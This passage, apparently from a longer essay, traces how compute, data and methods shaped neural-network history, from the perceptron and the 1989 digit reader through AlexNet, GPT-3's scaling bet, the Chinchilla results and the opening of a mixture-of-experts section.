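In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a perceptron with a single layer of weights cannot learn some very simple tasks, such as exclusive-or, which requires answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. With weights u and v and threshold t, the perceptron must answer yes to each input alone, so u > t and v > t. It must answer no when both are off, so t cannot be negative, and no when both are on, so u + v cannot exceed t. But the first two conditions give u + v > 2t, which is at least t, so no weights can meet all four conditions, however long the training.

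A second layer of units solves the problem, but in 1969 nobody had a practical way to train one. *A Sociological History of the Neural Network Controversy* (Olazaran, 1993) calls multilayer training the field's "reverse salient", the lagging part of a technology that holds back the rest. Minsky and Papert wrote that, in their intuitive judgement, extending perceptrons to many layers would prove "sterile". They offered this as a question for research, but many readers took it as a result. Symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules, was by then becoming the established approach. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, as Smithsonian Magazine recounts. Compute had little to do with this first rejection, because without a practical training method nobody could test multilayer networks even at small scale.

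Backpropagation compares a neural network's answer with the right one, then works backwards through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each weight contributed to the error. Paul Werbos described the method in 1974 and Yann LeCun in 1985, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues at Bell Laboratories used it to train a convolutional network with about 9,760 parameters to read handwritten digits from American zip codes. The network learned from 7,291 images of 16 by 16 pixels. After three days of training on a Sun workstation, it misread 5% of the test digits.

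OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis of the compute behind well-known results, counts each multiply-add as two operations and assumes that the forward and backward passes together take three times as many operations as the forward pass alone. By this method, the 1989 training run took about 6 × 10^10 FLOP.

### What a time traveller could have added in 1989

In 2022 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy rebuilt the 1989 network to see how much later knowledge could reduce its error. The original images seem to be lost, so he used handwritten digits from MNIST, a later and larger collection, and shrank them to the old size. His laptop trained the network in about 90 seconds, roughly 3,000 times faster than the original Sun workstation. He then changed the methods step by step, and separately trained the network on more data.

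| Version | Training images | Test error | Mistakes in 2,007 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1989 | 7,291 | 5.00% | 102 |
| Karpathy's reproduction | 7,291 | 4.09% | 82 |
| Modern loss function and optimiser | 7,291 | 3.59% | 72 |
| The same, with training images shifted by up to a pixel | 7,291 | 2.19% | 43 |
| The same, with dropout and a simpler activation function | 7,291 | 1.59% | 32 |
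| 1989 recipe with more data | 50,000 | 2.74% | 54 |
| Modern recipe with more data | 50,000 | 1.25% | 24 |

Later techniques removed about 60% of the mistakes, training on seven times as much data removed about a third, and doing both removed about 70%. The exact figures are uncertain because Karpathy watched the test score while choosing his changes, which makes the result look better than it should, and because there were so few mistakes that a difference of eight or ten misclassified digits could be luck.

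Most of the results in the table depend on compute. The full modern recipe needed 80 passes through the images instead of 23, which would have lengthened the original three-day training run to nearly twelve days. Training the 1989 recipe on 50,000 images for 100 passes took about 30 times as many steps as the original, which would have meant three months on the Sun. Karpathy did not train a larger network, but he concluded that a visitor to 1989 would soon have run out of improvements without a bigger computer, and that several later inventions, such as normalization layers, matter only in much larger models. Someone experimenting with 9,760 parameters would therefore have had no reason to keep those inventions.

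### The move to support vector machines

Banks adopted networks descended from the 1989 one to read cheques, but during the 1990s academic interest shifted to support vector machines. A support vector machine separates two classes by placing the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Its training problem has a single best solution, so the result does not depend on a lucky random start or a well-chosen learning rate, and it works well with a few thousand examples. The compute needed to train the standard version rises at least with the square of the number of examples, but this hardly mattered while data sets were small.

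In tests that most laboratories could afford, neural networks and support vector machines performed about equally well. LeCun and colleagues compared them on the MNIST handwritten digits in 1998. Their convolutional network misread 0.95% of the digits, or 0.8% when also trained on distorted copies, and the best support vector machine also misread 0.8%. By 2002, a support vector machine had reached an error rate of 0.56%. Networks without convolutional layers did worse, and the best had an error rate of 0.70% in 2003.

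Depth did not seem to help either. Backpropagation multiplies the error signal by the slope of the activation function at every layer it passes back through. The slope of the sigmoid function, a common choice at the time, is never more than a quarter. Unless large weights make up for it, eight layers shrink the signal by a factor of at least 65,000, and the early layers barely learn. A deep plain network would therefore have shown no gain over a shallow one in the usual training time.

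In 1995, Vladimir Vapnik, the co-inventor of support vector machines, bet a colleague at Bell Laboratories a dinner that within ten years nobody in their right mind would use neural networks like those then in use. LeCun signed as a witness. Vapnik lost, but the colleague also lost his own bet that people would understand by 2000 why large networks worked so well.

Neural networks did better on small tests than their reputation in the field suggested. In 2003 a convolutional network trained on elastically distorted digits reached an error rate of 0.40% on MNIST, compared with 0.56% for a support vector machine. The difference was 16 digits in 10,000, which may be partly luck, and MNIST was only one task. Still, the benchmark alone gave researchers no reason to drop convolutional networks after 2003.

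A small group kept working on neural networks throughout. In 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research began funding a programme that Hinton led from Toronto, with LeCun and Yoshua Bengio among its members. LeCun later recalled that they had trouble getting papers published and that the programme gave them somewhere to exchange ideas. In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues showed how to train a deep network one layer at a time. Each layer learned to model the one below it without labels, and then the whole network was adjusted together. The method reached 1.25% error on MNIST without any built-in knowledge of images, against 1.4% for a comparable support vector machine. This small improvement drew people back to deep networks.

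### Graphics chips

Graphics chips carry out many simple calculations at once, which suits the arithmetic of neural networks. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) trained the kind of network Hinton introduced in 2006 on a consumer card, the Nvidia GTX 280. Training ran up to 70 times faster than on a dual-core processor, and the time for a four-layer network with 100 million parameters fell from several weeks to about a day. The published applications they listed had used between 1.6 and 3.8 million parameters, which they attributed partly to slow training. They measured speed but not accuracy, so they showed only that a proper test of networks this large had become practical.

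In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) used the same model of graphics card to test whether deep plain networks really failed with ordinary backpropagation or only needed more training. They attributed the lack of earlier literature on the question to training time, which could reach weeks or months on a standard processor. The card was about 40 times faster, and networks of up to 12 million weights, trained on continually distorted images, went below 1% error in less than two hours.

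As the networks grew from 1.34 to 3.26, 6.69 and 12.11 million weights, the error fell from 0.49% to 0.46%, 0.41% and 0.35%. Size alone did not decide the result, since a deeper but narrower network with 8.86 million weights had an error of 0.44%, worse than the network with 6.69 million. The best network beat the previous record of 0.39% by four digits in 10,000, a difference well within what chance could produce, although Cireşan and colleagues called it significant. The steady improvement with size is better evidence than the record, as is the ability of such a simple method to match much more elaborate ones.

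Their timings also show why nobody had found this earlier. They estimated that the processors used for the MNIST results of the 1990s were at most a twentieth as fast as those of 2010. A run that took two hours on the card would have taken about 80 hours on a 2010 processor and more than two months on one from the 1990s. The best network took 114.5 hours on the card, and would have taken about six months on the 2010 processor and ten years on the older one.

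A year later the same group moved on to convolutional networks and pictures of objects. Cireşan, Meier and colleagues used one desktop computer with four graphics cards in *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (2011). Networks with two, three, four and seven hidden layers had error rates of 1.02%, 0.55%, 0.38% and 0.35% on MNIST. The group also reported the best published results on two sets of object pictures, with 19.51% error on CIFAR10 and 2.53% on NORB, where the old record was 2.87%. The NORB result is less convincing because identical networks with different random starts had error rates from 1.72% to 3.69%. But small-scale tests should look for trends like the improvement with depth, which appeared on a machine that a student could assemble. The group confirmed the pattern in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs*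 (2011), where combining the votes of several networks gave a lower error rate than any published method on MNIST.

### AlexNet

In 2009 Fei-Fei Li and colleagues began publishing ImageNet, a collection of pictures whose labels they had paid online workers to check. From 2010 its organisers ran a yearly contest with about 1.2 million training pictures in 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, all at the University of Toronto, won in 2012 with a convolutional network of 60 million parameters, later called AlexNet. The contest measured top-5 error, the share of pictures for which the right label is not among the program's five best guesses. Their paper *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) reported 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, which relied on hand-designed image features.

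They trained the network in five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, consumer graphics cards that sold for about $500 each. OpenAI estimated the compute at 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP by counting operations, and at 5 × 10^17 by multiplying the cards' peak speed by the training time and an assumed one-third utilisation. The two estimates agree well, though either could be off by a factor of about two. The run used nearly eight million times the compute of the 1989 digit reader. At the speed and price assumed earlier for an H800, it would now take about half an hour and cost about a dollar.

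The five to six days of training produced one network, but the 15.3% error rate came from averaging the predictions of seven. Krizhevsky and colleagues had first trained two of the seven on a larger ImageNet release of about 15 million images. A single network trained only on the contest images had an error rate of 18.2% on the validation images. The winning entry therefore took at least seven times the usual estimate of AlexNet's compute, not counting failed attempts. Even so, a single network was far ahead of the runner-up and needed little more than two graphics cards and a week of training.

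### A week on the fastest computer of 1997

The fastest computer in the world in June 1997 was ASCI Red, which Intel built for Sandia National Laboratories. It reached 1.068 × 10^12 FLOP per second on a standard test, according to TOP500's *No. 1 system from June 1997 to June 2000*, and TOP500 lists its theoretical peak at that date as 1.453 × 10^12. Training AlexNet, which took 5 × 10^17 FLOP, would have taken ASCI Red 5.4 days at the tested speed and 4 days at its theoretical peak.

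These figures are optimistic. OpenAI assumes that neural network training reaches about 17% of peak speed on ordinary processors, which would lengthen the run to 23 days. It may have taken even longer, because ASCI Red spread its work over 7,264 processors and AlexNet updated its weights after every 128 pictures, so the processors would have spent much of their time exchanging results. Cireşan and colleagues said that communication delays made clusters useless for their own training. ASCI Red's 1,212 gigabytes of memory could have held the 1.2 million pictures, which take up about 240 gigabytes at the size Krizhevsky and colleagues used.

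Price was a bigger obstacle. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia Putting Expertise in Advanced Software Applications into Teraflops Supercomputer* reported that the contract was worth $55 million. The US government wanted the machine for simulating nuclear weapons, and it ran until 2005. Spread evenly over its years of service, the price comes to about $130,000 a week, so a 23-day run would have used more than $400,000 worth of the machine, not counting electricity or staff. No laboratory would have lent it for that long to an unfashionable method of labelling photographs, and finding a working training recipe usually takes many runs.

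### What compute cannot explain

Labelled images would have been harder to find in 1997 than computing power. ImageNet depended on a web full of photographs and on a marketplace where thousands of people would check labels for a few cents each, and neither existed then at the necessary size. Krizhevsky and colleagues had to take steps to prevent memorisation in their 60-million-parameter network even with 1.2 million images. A network that size would have memorised the few thousand labelled images available in the 1990s.

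Earlier researchers also lacked AlexNet's combination of training techniques. AlexNet used an activation function that passes positive numbers through unchanged, so the error signal does not shrink at every layer, and it used dropout, which Hinton's group published only in 2012. Software was also limited. Until Nvidia released its CUDA programming language in 2007, researchers training a network on a graphics card had to write the calculation as a series of drawing operations.

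Hinton has listed four problems with backpropagation in 1986. The labelled data sets were "thousands of times too small", the computers were "millions of times too slow", and he and his colleagues had chosen the starting weights and the activation function badly. The claim about computers fits the eight-million-fold gap between the 1989 digit reader and AlexNet. The claim about data is too strong if it refers to the number of images, which grew about 165-fold between the two networks, but not if it refers to pixels.

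By 2019 researchers had found network designs that matched AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less compute. OpenAI estimates that the compute behind headline results doubled about every two years before 2012, so a 44-fold saving was equal to about eleven years of hardware progress. By this reckoning, not knowing the better designs delayed the result about as much as a decade of slow chips did. If researchers had known the 2019 designs in 1997 and had the training images, the ASCI Red supercomputer could have trained a network to AlexNet's accuracy in about three hours at its tested speed, or in half a day at 17% of its peak speed.

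But slow chips were part of the reason nobody had the right recipe by about 2008. OpenAI estimates that one of the experiments behind dropout took a graphics card four days. At the fortyfold speed-up that Cireşan and colleagues measured, an ordinary processor would have needed more than five months, and few people would wait that long to test a speculative trick. Slow chips also put the test out of reach on ordinary budgets until about 2008. Even with unlimited chips, a laboratory in 2000 would have had no suitable data to train on.

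### Applying the three rules

In 1990 the cut-off rule would have kept neural networks for reading digits, where they worked. It could not have judged them on photographs, because nobody had enough compute to run a test. The trend rule would not have helped either, because predicting AlexNet from the digit reader meant extending a trend across nearly seven orders of magnitude of compute, two more than Gundlach and colleagues attempted for transformers. A reserve would also have failed, because no computer available in 1990 was fast enough for the test. Even in December 1995 the record speed for any computer was 2.81 × 10^11 FLOP per second, according to Sandia National Laboratories. Training AlexNet at that speed would have taken three weeks with perfect efficiency.

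By 2000 the cut-off rule favours dropping neural networks, because they only tied with support vector machines on MNIST and were harder to train. The trend rule gives a mixed result. Making plain networks deeper showed no gain, but convolutional networks kept improving as distorted images were added to their training data, which should have counted in their favour. These gains were hard to see on MNIST because the best methods already read more than 99% of the digits correctly.

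The reserve rule does worst at this date. If a laboratory had won three weeks on a supercomputer and trained a huge network with the activation functions of the day on whatever labelled pictures it could gather, the network would very probably have failed to learn in its early layers or memorised the pictures. The field would have taken this as proof that size does not help. An expensive run can also produce a false negative if the training method and data are inadequate.

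Applying any of the three rules in 2009 would have meant keeping the idea. The graphics card that Raina and colleagues used was on sale, and a day on it was enough to train Cireşan's smallest network to 0.49% error, better than the support vector machine's 0.56%. Four runs on one card, taking about ten days in all, would have shown the error falling as the network grew. Cireşan and colleagues published that result in March 2010 and extended it to pictures of objects in 2011. A cheap test could therefore have given a clear signal from about 2008, and did from 2010, two years before AlexNet. Because the run that convinced the field cost less than a used car, nobody needed a reserve.

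A researcher with limited compute would have had fair reason to leave neural networks in the late 1990s, but should have returned by 2010. Most of the field came back in 2012 or later. The delay of about two years had more to do with researchers' attention than with compute, since the papers were public and the graphics cards were on sale.

### Patient funding or falling prices

One explanation for the revival of neural networks is that a few researchers kept working on them. Without the Canadian programme, on this view, there would have been no layer-by-layer training in 2006, no students in Toronto who knew how to make deep networks work, and no AlexNet. Another is that cheap graphics chips would have revived neural networks anyway, in which case the field lost less by neglecting them. LeCun leans at least partly towards the hardware explanation, and titled one of his 2019 slides "The History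 of Neural Nets is Inextricable from Hardware". Cireşan and colleagues went further and suggested that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms.

Several teams ran neural networks on graphics chips without waiting for Hinton's. Cireşan's papers cite attempts from 2005 onwards. His own group, which worked in Lugano with money from a Swiss government commission for technology and innovation, had good results on images of objects a year before AlexNet. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of those papers, later wrote a rival history of the field, *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022). Participants have an interest in who gets credit, so the dates on their papers are better evidence than their recollections. Those dates suggest that a network like AlexNet would have appeared within a few years without the Toronto group.

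OpenAI also found that the compute behind notable AI results grew roughly in step with hardware between 1959 and 2012, with little visible effect from periods of disappointment in the field. This fits the second account only loosely. The analysis covers results that people still remember, and its estimates for the older ones are meant to be accurate only to an order of magnitude. Compute per result also doesn't measure how many people were working on the problem.

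The independent teams were also in the minority, which weakens the second account. Raina and colleagues built on Hinton's 2006 method, and the Lugano group had worked on neural networks through the years when they were out of favor. Cheap graphics cards would have been of little use if nobody remembered how to train a deep network. Backpropagation is simple enough to reinvent, and textbooks still taught it, so knowledge of it would probably have survived. Rebuilding the practical skill might have taken several years, though there is no way to tell from the history how many.

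Before 2012, neither the Toronto group nor the Swiss one received anything like a supercomputer's time. They had salaries, ordinary workstations and permission to work on something unpopular. This was enough, because no large run that anyone could have bought before about 2008 would have shown whether the idea worked. In this case, a reserve of researchers would have been more useful than a reserve of compute.

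## The decision to train GPT-3

In May 2020 OpenAI presented GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters. Its design was nearly the same as that of GPT-2, the 1.5-billion-parameter model OpenAI had released the year before. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) describes the work as a fairly direct scaling up of the model, its training text and the length of training. The main change to the network was the use of sparse attention in some layers to save compute. Training processed 300 billion tokens and took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly ten times the compute used to train T5-11B, a large language model from Google.

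At the time, companies usually built a language system by training a model on general text and then fine-tuning it, which meant training it further on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of one task. OpenAI bet that a large enough model could do without fine-tuning. A user would put a few solved examples into the prompt, the text the model continues, and the model would learn the task from them with no change to its parameters. This is called few-shot learning. In zero-shot use, the prompt contains only an instruction.

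Chuan Li of Lambda, a company that rents out graphics chips, estimated in June 2020 that the training run would cost about $4.6 million. He assumed Nvidia V100 chips, the type OpenAI used, running at 2.8 × 10^13 FLOP per second and renting for $1.50 an hour. At that speed, one chip would have needed 355 years. Stanford's 2024 AI Index put the cost at about $4.3 million. Both figures leave out salaries, failed runs and smaller experiments. At the speed and price assumed earlier for an H800, the same run would now cost about $700,000.

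OpenAI's program for removing test questions from GPT-3's training text had a bug that left some of them in. Brown and colleagues found retraining too expensive, so they measured how much the overlap affected each test and left out several tests that appeared almost entirely in the training text.

### What a scaling law could forecast

Researchers had good reason to expect that a larger model would predict text better. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017), Hestness, Narang and colleagues at Baidu had found that error falls as a power law in translation, language modelling, image processing and speech recognition. In January 2020, four months before GPT-3 appeared, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, which made the forecast precise enough to plan a training run.

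Their law for training compute is L = (K/C)^a, where L is the loss and C the compute. Taking logarithms gives log L = a log K − a log C, so the law is a straight line on logarithmic scales. Researchers plot the lowest loss reached with each amount of compute on these scales and fit a line to the points. The slope gives a, and the height gives K. They then extend the line to predict the loss at the compute they intend to use.

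Kaplan and colleagues found a = 0.050 and K of about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, so each tenfold rise in compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89. For the compute OpenAI used to train versions of GPT-3 with 1.3, 13 and 175 billion parameters, the formula gives losses of 2.25, 2.01 and 1.76. A model with a loss of 2.25 typically gives the correct next token a probability of about 10.5%, and one with a loss of 1.76 gives it about 17%. These values are only a guide, because OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a different mixture of text.

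The largest model in the fit had 1.5 billion parameters and took about 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP to train, if it ran for the study's standard number of steps. Projecting to GPT-3 meant extending the line over a 270-fold rise in compute, but the line already covered eight orders of magnitude, and Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend at the upper end. Brown and colleagues later reported that GPT-3's loss departed from the line slightly, if at all. Kaplan and colleagues knew that the formula must fail at some size because it has no term for irreducible loss, but this matters more for the much larger runs that followed GPT-3.

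Better next-token prediction did not clearly justify spending $4.6 million. GPT-3's value depended on few-shot learning, for which the evidence was much weaker. GPT-2 had correctly answered only 4% of the questions in Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, and by 2020 its score on a test of conversation about a passage was more than 35 points behind the best system. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) describes few-shot ability as mostly absent from GPT-2. Brown and colleagues argued that a model picks up many skills while learning to predict text, so its ability to learn from a prompt "might show similarly strong gains with scale". They called this plausible and presented GPT-3 as the test of it.

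*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which records a discussion among researchers after GPT-3's release, notes that participants found it remarkable that the model's abilities came merely from scaling up the model and its data.

### What the smaller models could do

Brown and colleagues trained eight models of the same design, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same 300 billion tokens. Because the amount of text stayed fixed, compute grew in proportion to model size rather than to its square. The seven smaller models together took 14% as much compute as the largest. The table gives the models' few-shot scores on four tests. TriviaQA consists of general-knowledge questions that the model must answer from memory. In LAMBADA, the model must supply the last word of a passage.

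| Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) | TriviaQA | LAMBADA | Two-digit addition | Two-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.3 × 10^20 | 7.0% | 22.0% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| 350 million | 6.4 × 10^20 | 16.3% | 40.4% | 4.1% | 2.9% |
| 760 million | 1.4 × 10^21 | 26.5% | 63.2% | 3.5% | 2.7% |
| 1.3 billion | 2.4 × 10^21 | 32.1% | 57.0% | 4.5% | 2.9% |
| 2.7 billion | 4.8 × 10^21 | 42.3% | 78.1% | 8.9% | 4.3% |
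| 6.7 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 | 51.6% | 79.1% | 11.9% | 6.1% |
| 13 billion | 2.3 × 10^22 | 57.5% | 81.3% | 55.5% | 7.1% |
| 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 | 71.2% | 86.4% | 100.0% | 29.2% |

A researcher in 2020 who could afford nothing above 1.3 billion parameters could have trained the four smallest models for about $68,000 in total at Li's prices. Accuracy on TriviaQA rose clearly across these models, gaining 25 points as size increased tenfold. A straight line through the first and last of the four points, plotted against the logarithm of size, reaches 85% at 175 billion parameters. The actual score was 71%, so the projection was too high, but it correctly predicted further improvement.

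On addition, the same researcher would have seen almost no sign of ability. Extrapolating from the scores of 2.0%, 4.1%, 3.5% and 4.5% gives about 10% at 175 billion parameters, but GPT-3 got every problem right at that size. On LAMBADA, the 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 63.6% with no examples and 57.0% with them, so the researcher could reasonably have concluded that putting examples in the prompt does harm. The next larger model, with 2.7 billion parameters, scored 67.1% without examples and 78.1% with them, and examples helped at every larger size. The curves cross as they did for Vision Transformers, although the zero-shot prompts used a different format and the 760-million-parameter model had already done slightly better with examples.

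With a budget for 13 billion parameters, about $340,000 at Li's prices, the results would have looked more promising. Accuracy on addition had jumped from 11.9% to 55.5% in a single doubling of size. TriviaQA gave clearer evidence because the results could be compared with those of Google's T5. A fine-tuned T5-11B, also answering from memory, scored 50.1%. The 13-billion model scored 57.5% with 64 examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning, after about 30% less training compute. Even the 6.7-billion model, with about a third of T5's compute, scored 51.6%. But a version of T5 with extra training suited to answering questions scored 60.5%, and only the full-size GPT-3 beat that.

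A researcher who stopped at 13 billion parameters would still have missed substantial gains. Extending the smaller models' multiplication scores in a straight line gives about 10% for the largest model, GPT-3, which scored 29.2%. On the hardest round of ANLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, every model up to 13 billion parameters scored about 33%, the same as random guessing, while GPT-3 scored 40.2%.

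The arithmetic results are fairly solid. Each score comes from 2,000 problems, and when Brown and colleagues searched the training text for their three-digit additions, they found only 17 of the 2,000, so GPT-3 had not simply memorised the answers. But the model size at which the ability appears depends on the prompt. The 13-billion-parameter model solved 73.0% of two-digit additions after one example and only 55.5% after fifty, so someone who tested one model with one prompt format could easily have overestimated or underestimated the ability.

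### The dispute over emergent abilities

Scores like those for addition led researchers to argue about whether anyone can predict what a larger model will do. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so extrapolating from the smaller ones would not predict it. They collected dozens of examples from several model families, including GPT-3's arithmetic, in which scores stayed near chance across a wide range of model sizes and then rose steeply.

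Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. If an answer has five parts and a model gets each one right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^5. As p rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.7 to 0.9, the share of fully correct answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%, so all-or-nothing scoring makes smooth improvement look like a jump. When they gave models from the GPT-3 family partial credit on arithmetic, the jumps mostly became smooth curves. They also reported that more than 92% of the emergent abilities claimed for a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, one of which requires an exact match.

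This is a strong argument about what the jumps mean, but it gives limited help to a researcher who has only a small model. Partial credit could have shown that the 1.3-billion-parameter model was getting closer to the right sums. It would not have shown at what size the sums become reliable, and a user who wants to add two numbers needs the whole answer to be right. The researcher would also have had to choose partial credit as the measure before knowing that there was any progress to find.

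Later work suggests that the choice of measure explains part of the irregularity. Lourie and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2026 in which better measures reduced the unpredictable behaviour without removing it. They also cite their own group's 2025 finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably. On some tasks the score falls as models grow, or falls and then rises again. So a researcher who finds no trend on one randomly chosen task has learned little about the model, and should probably look at several.

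The loss is the better quantity to forecast, since it tracks ability as long as the training data stays the same. But forecasting a loss that no model has yet reached does not show which abilities go with it. Before 2020, the scaling law could predict that a 175-billion-parameter model would reach a loss of about 1.76, but not that it would do three-digit subtraction correctly 94% of the time.

### Too large a model and too little text

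The scaling law also gave the wrong split of compute between model size and training text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, so most of any extra compute should go into a larger model. With 100 times the compute, the model should grow 29-fold and the text only about 3.5-fold. OpenAI followed this advice, and Brown and colleagues wrote that they had trained much larger models on far fewer tokens than was usual.

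*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, recommended increasing parameters and training tokens in equal proportion, so a hundredfold increase in compute would mean ten times as many of each. To show the advantage of this approach, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about as much compute as their earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and it did better on nearly every test. Their results imply that a model should have about 20 training tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 had 1.7. At 20 tokens per parameter, GPT-3's compute would have been enough to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

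Estimates of how much compute GPT-3 wasted depend on the fitted formula. Under the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published, a model with a better balance of size and training text would have needed about a third of the compute to reach the loss predicted for GPT-3. Researchers at Epoch AI refitted the same data in 2024 and found a saving of only about 1.6x. Gundlach and colleagues estimated that switching from Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's gave a 3.7x gain for a typical large model of 2023, assuming that developers had followed each rule in turn, which nobody knows for many models. Even the 1.6x estimate is comparable to most of the single improvements they measured. GPT-3 was also over three times as large as it needed to be, which made every token it generated more expensive, and Brown and colleagues listed the cost and inconvenience of running it among its limitations.

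Part of the error came from fitting the law to small models. Kaplan and colleagues did not count the parameters in the embedding table, which holds a list of numbers for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, because the trends looked cleaner without them. In one of their small models, with two layers and a width of 128, the table has 6.4 million parameters, about sixteen times the 0.4 million they counted. In their 1.5-billion-parameter model, it adds only about 5%. Across the small models, the counted parameters therefore grew much faster than the total, which made the best model size seem to rise faster with compute than it does. Gundlach and colleagues report two further causes from later studies, the small range of model sizes and the use of the same learning-rate warm-up length in every run.

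Lourie and colleagues weigh these causes differently. They fitted scaling laws using six ways of counting parameters, found little difference between the results, and put far more of the blame on poor tuning of the small models. Whichever cause mattered most, the fall in loss projected from the small runs held over another two orders of magnitude, but the best model size projected from the same runs did not. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the two rules are about equally efficient at the sizes Kaplan tested and diverge at larger ones, so tests at the smaller sizes would hardly have exposed the mistake.

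By the same arithmetic, a researcher with modest compute could have seen more than the 1.3-billion-parameter model showed. That model was trained on about 230 tokens per parameter, over ten times Hoffmann's proportion. The same compute would have trained a model of about 4.5 billion parameters on 89 billion tokens. Going by the table, that model would have been large enough for examples in the prompt to help on LAMBADA. The 13-billion-parameter model, at 23 tokens per parameter, was close to the best use of its compute.

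### Applying the three rules

In 2020, fine-tuning was the natural baseline for the cut-off rule. On SuperGLUE, a set of eight language-understanding tasks, a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a Google model from 2018, scored 69.0. With 32 examples per task in the prompt, the 1.3-billion-parameter model averaged 60.0, although its training had used more than four times as much compute as BERT-Large's. The 13-billion-parameter model averaged 66.9 with 43 times the compute. Brown and colleagues scored their smaller models on a different set of questions, so the comparison is rough, but applying the rule would mean dropping the idea at both sizes. On TriviaQA, it would mean dropping the idea at 1.3 billion parameters and keeping it at 13 billion, so the decision depended as much on the choice of test as on the budget.

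The trend rule does much better. Extrapolating the SuperGLUE scores of the four smallest models gives about 80 at full size, and extrapolating those of the seven smallest gives about 76. The largest model scored 73.2 on the same questions. Either projection would have led a researcher to expect few-shot learning to overtake a fine-tuned BERT-Large soon. The loss supported the same conclusion. A researcher who tracked only arithmetic would have stopped, so the trend rule works here if it covers several tasks.

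Under the reserve rule, the idea was a reasonable candidate for the reserve. Examples in the prompt lowered accuracy on LAMBADA at 1.3 billion parameters but raised it at 2.7 billion, and the proposed mechanism gave a reason to expect the ability to grow. A laboratory that reserved a fifth of its compute would have needed a yearly budget of about $23 million to fit one $4.6 million run into the reserve. No university group had that much, but OpenAI did, with a $1 billion investment from Microsoft in 2019 and the use of a Microsoft cluster.

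None of the rules determines whether the result was worth having. At full size, GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE's official test, while the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0. GPT-3 did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. A researcher who wanted the highest score on each benchmark could have known every result in advance and still turned the project down. OpenAI gained a single model that did many tasks passably without any labelled data for them, an ability that single-task leaderboards don't measure.

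### Why other companies did not make the bet

Several organisations had the means to train a model as large as GPT-3. Before it appeared, Nvidia had trained a language model with 8 billion parameters, Google one with 11 billion and Microsoft one with 17 billion. Their results gave them little reason to train one ten times larger. Microsoft's model was twice the size of Nvidia's but scored only 1.5% higher on LAMBADA. *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), by Yonatan Bisk and colleagues, concluded that expanding hardware and data by further orders of magnitude was "not the path forward".

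The conclusion that returns were diminishing came from testing models without examples in their prompts, which hid much of what they could do. With examples, the 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 scored 78.1% on LAMBADA, against 68.0% for Microsoft's model, which was six times its size. The examples indicate that the answer is always a single word, information a language model otherwise lacks.

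A few people at OpenAI had strong views before the evidence was available. The GPT-3 paper's contributions statement credits Kaplan and McCandlish with first predicting that a giant language model would show continued gains, Alec Radford with first demonstrating few-shot learning in language models, and Ilya Sutskever with early advocacy of scaling. Dario Amodei designed and led the research. So the people who fitted the scaling law also worked on the model it was meant to justify, and could act on the law before outsiders had read it.

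In a 2024 interview with the *Latent Space* podcast, David Luan, who ran engineering at OpenAI before he moved to Google, said that Google's Brain team gave its researchers credits to buy chip time. Anyone who wanted to do a giant training run had to persuade about twenty colleagues to give up their own work, which he said was very hard to do from the bottom up. He attributed OpenAI's lead to its willingness to concentrate on a few large projects.

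Luan had helped run the winning side and was speaking four years later, so his account deserves some caution. It also leaves out the real scientific doubts. But it describes a way of rationing compute that differs from all three rules. Each researcher could sensibly use their share on ideas that looked good at the scale it allowed, but no one had the authority to commit enough compute for a run the size of GPT-3. Google had already used 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP on T5-11B, so it could have done a run of GPT-3's size if someone had been able to pool the credits.

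## Mixture-of-experts models

A month after OpenAI presented GPT-3, researchers at Google described a translation model with 600 billion parameters, more than three times as many as GPT-3. It took far less compute to train because it used only a small part of the network for each token. Mixture-of-experts models store many more parameters than they use for each token, so they should appeal most to people who are short of compute.

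### How a mixture-of-experts layer works

A transformer alternates attention layers with feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Each feed-forward layer multiplies the list of numbers that represents a token by one table of weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second table. In the standard design, feed-forward layers hold two thirds of the parameters and do most of the arithmetic.

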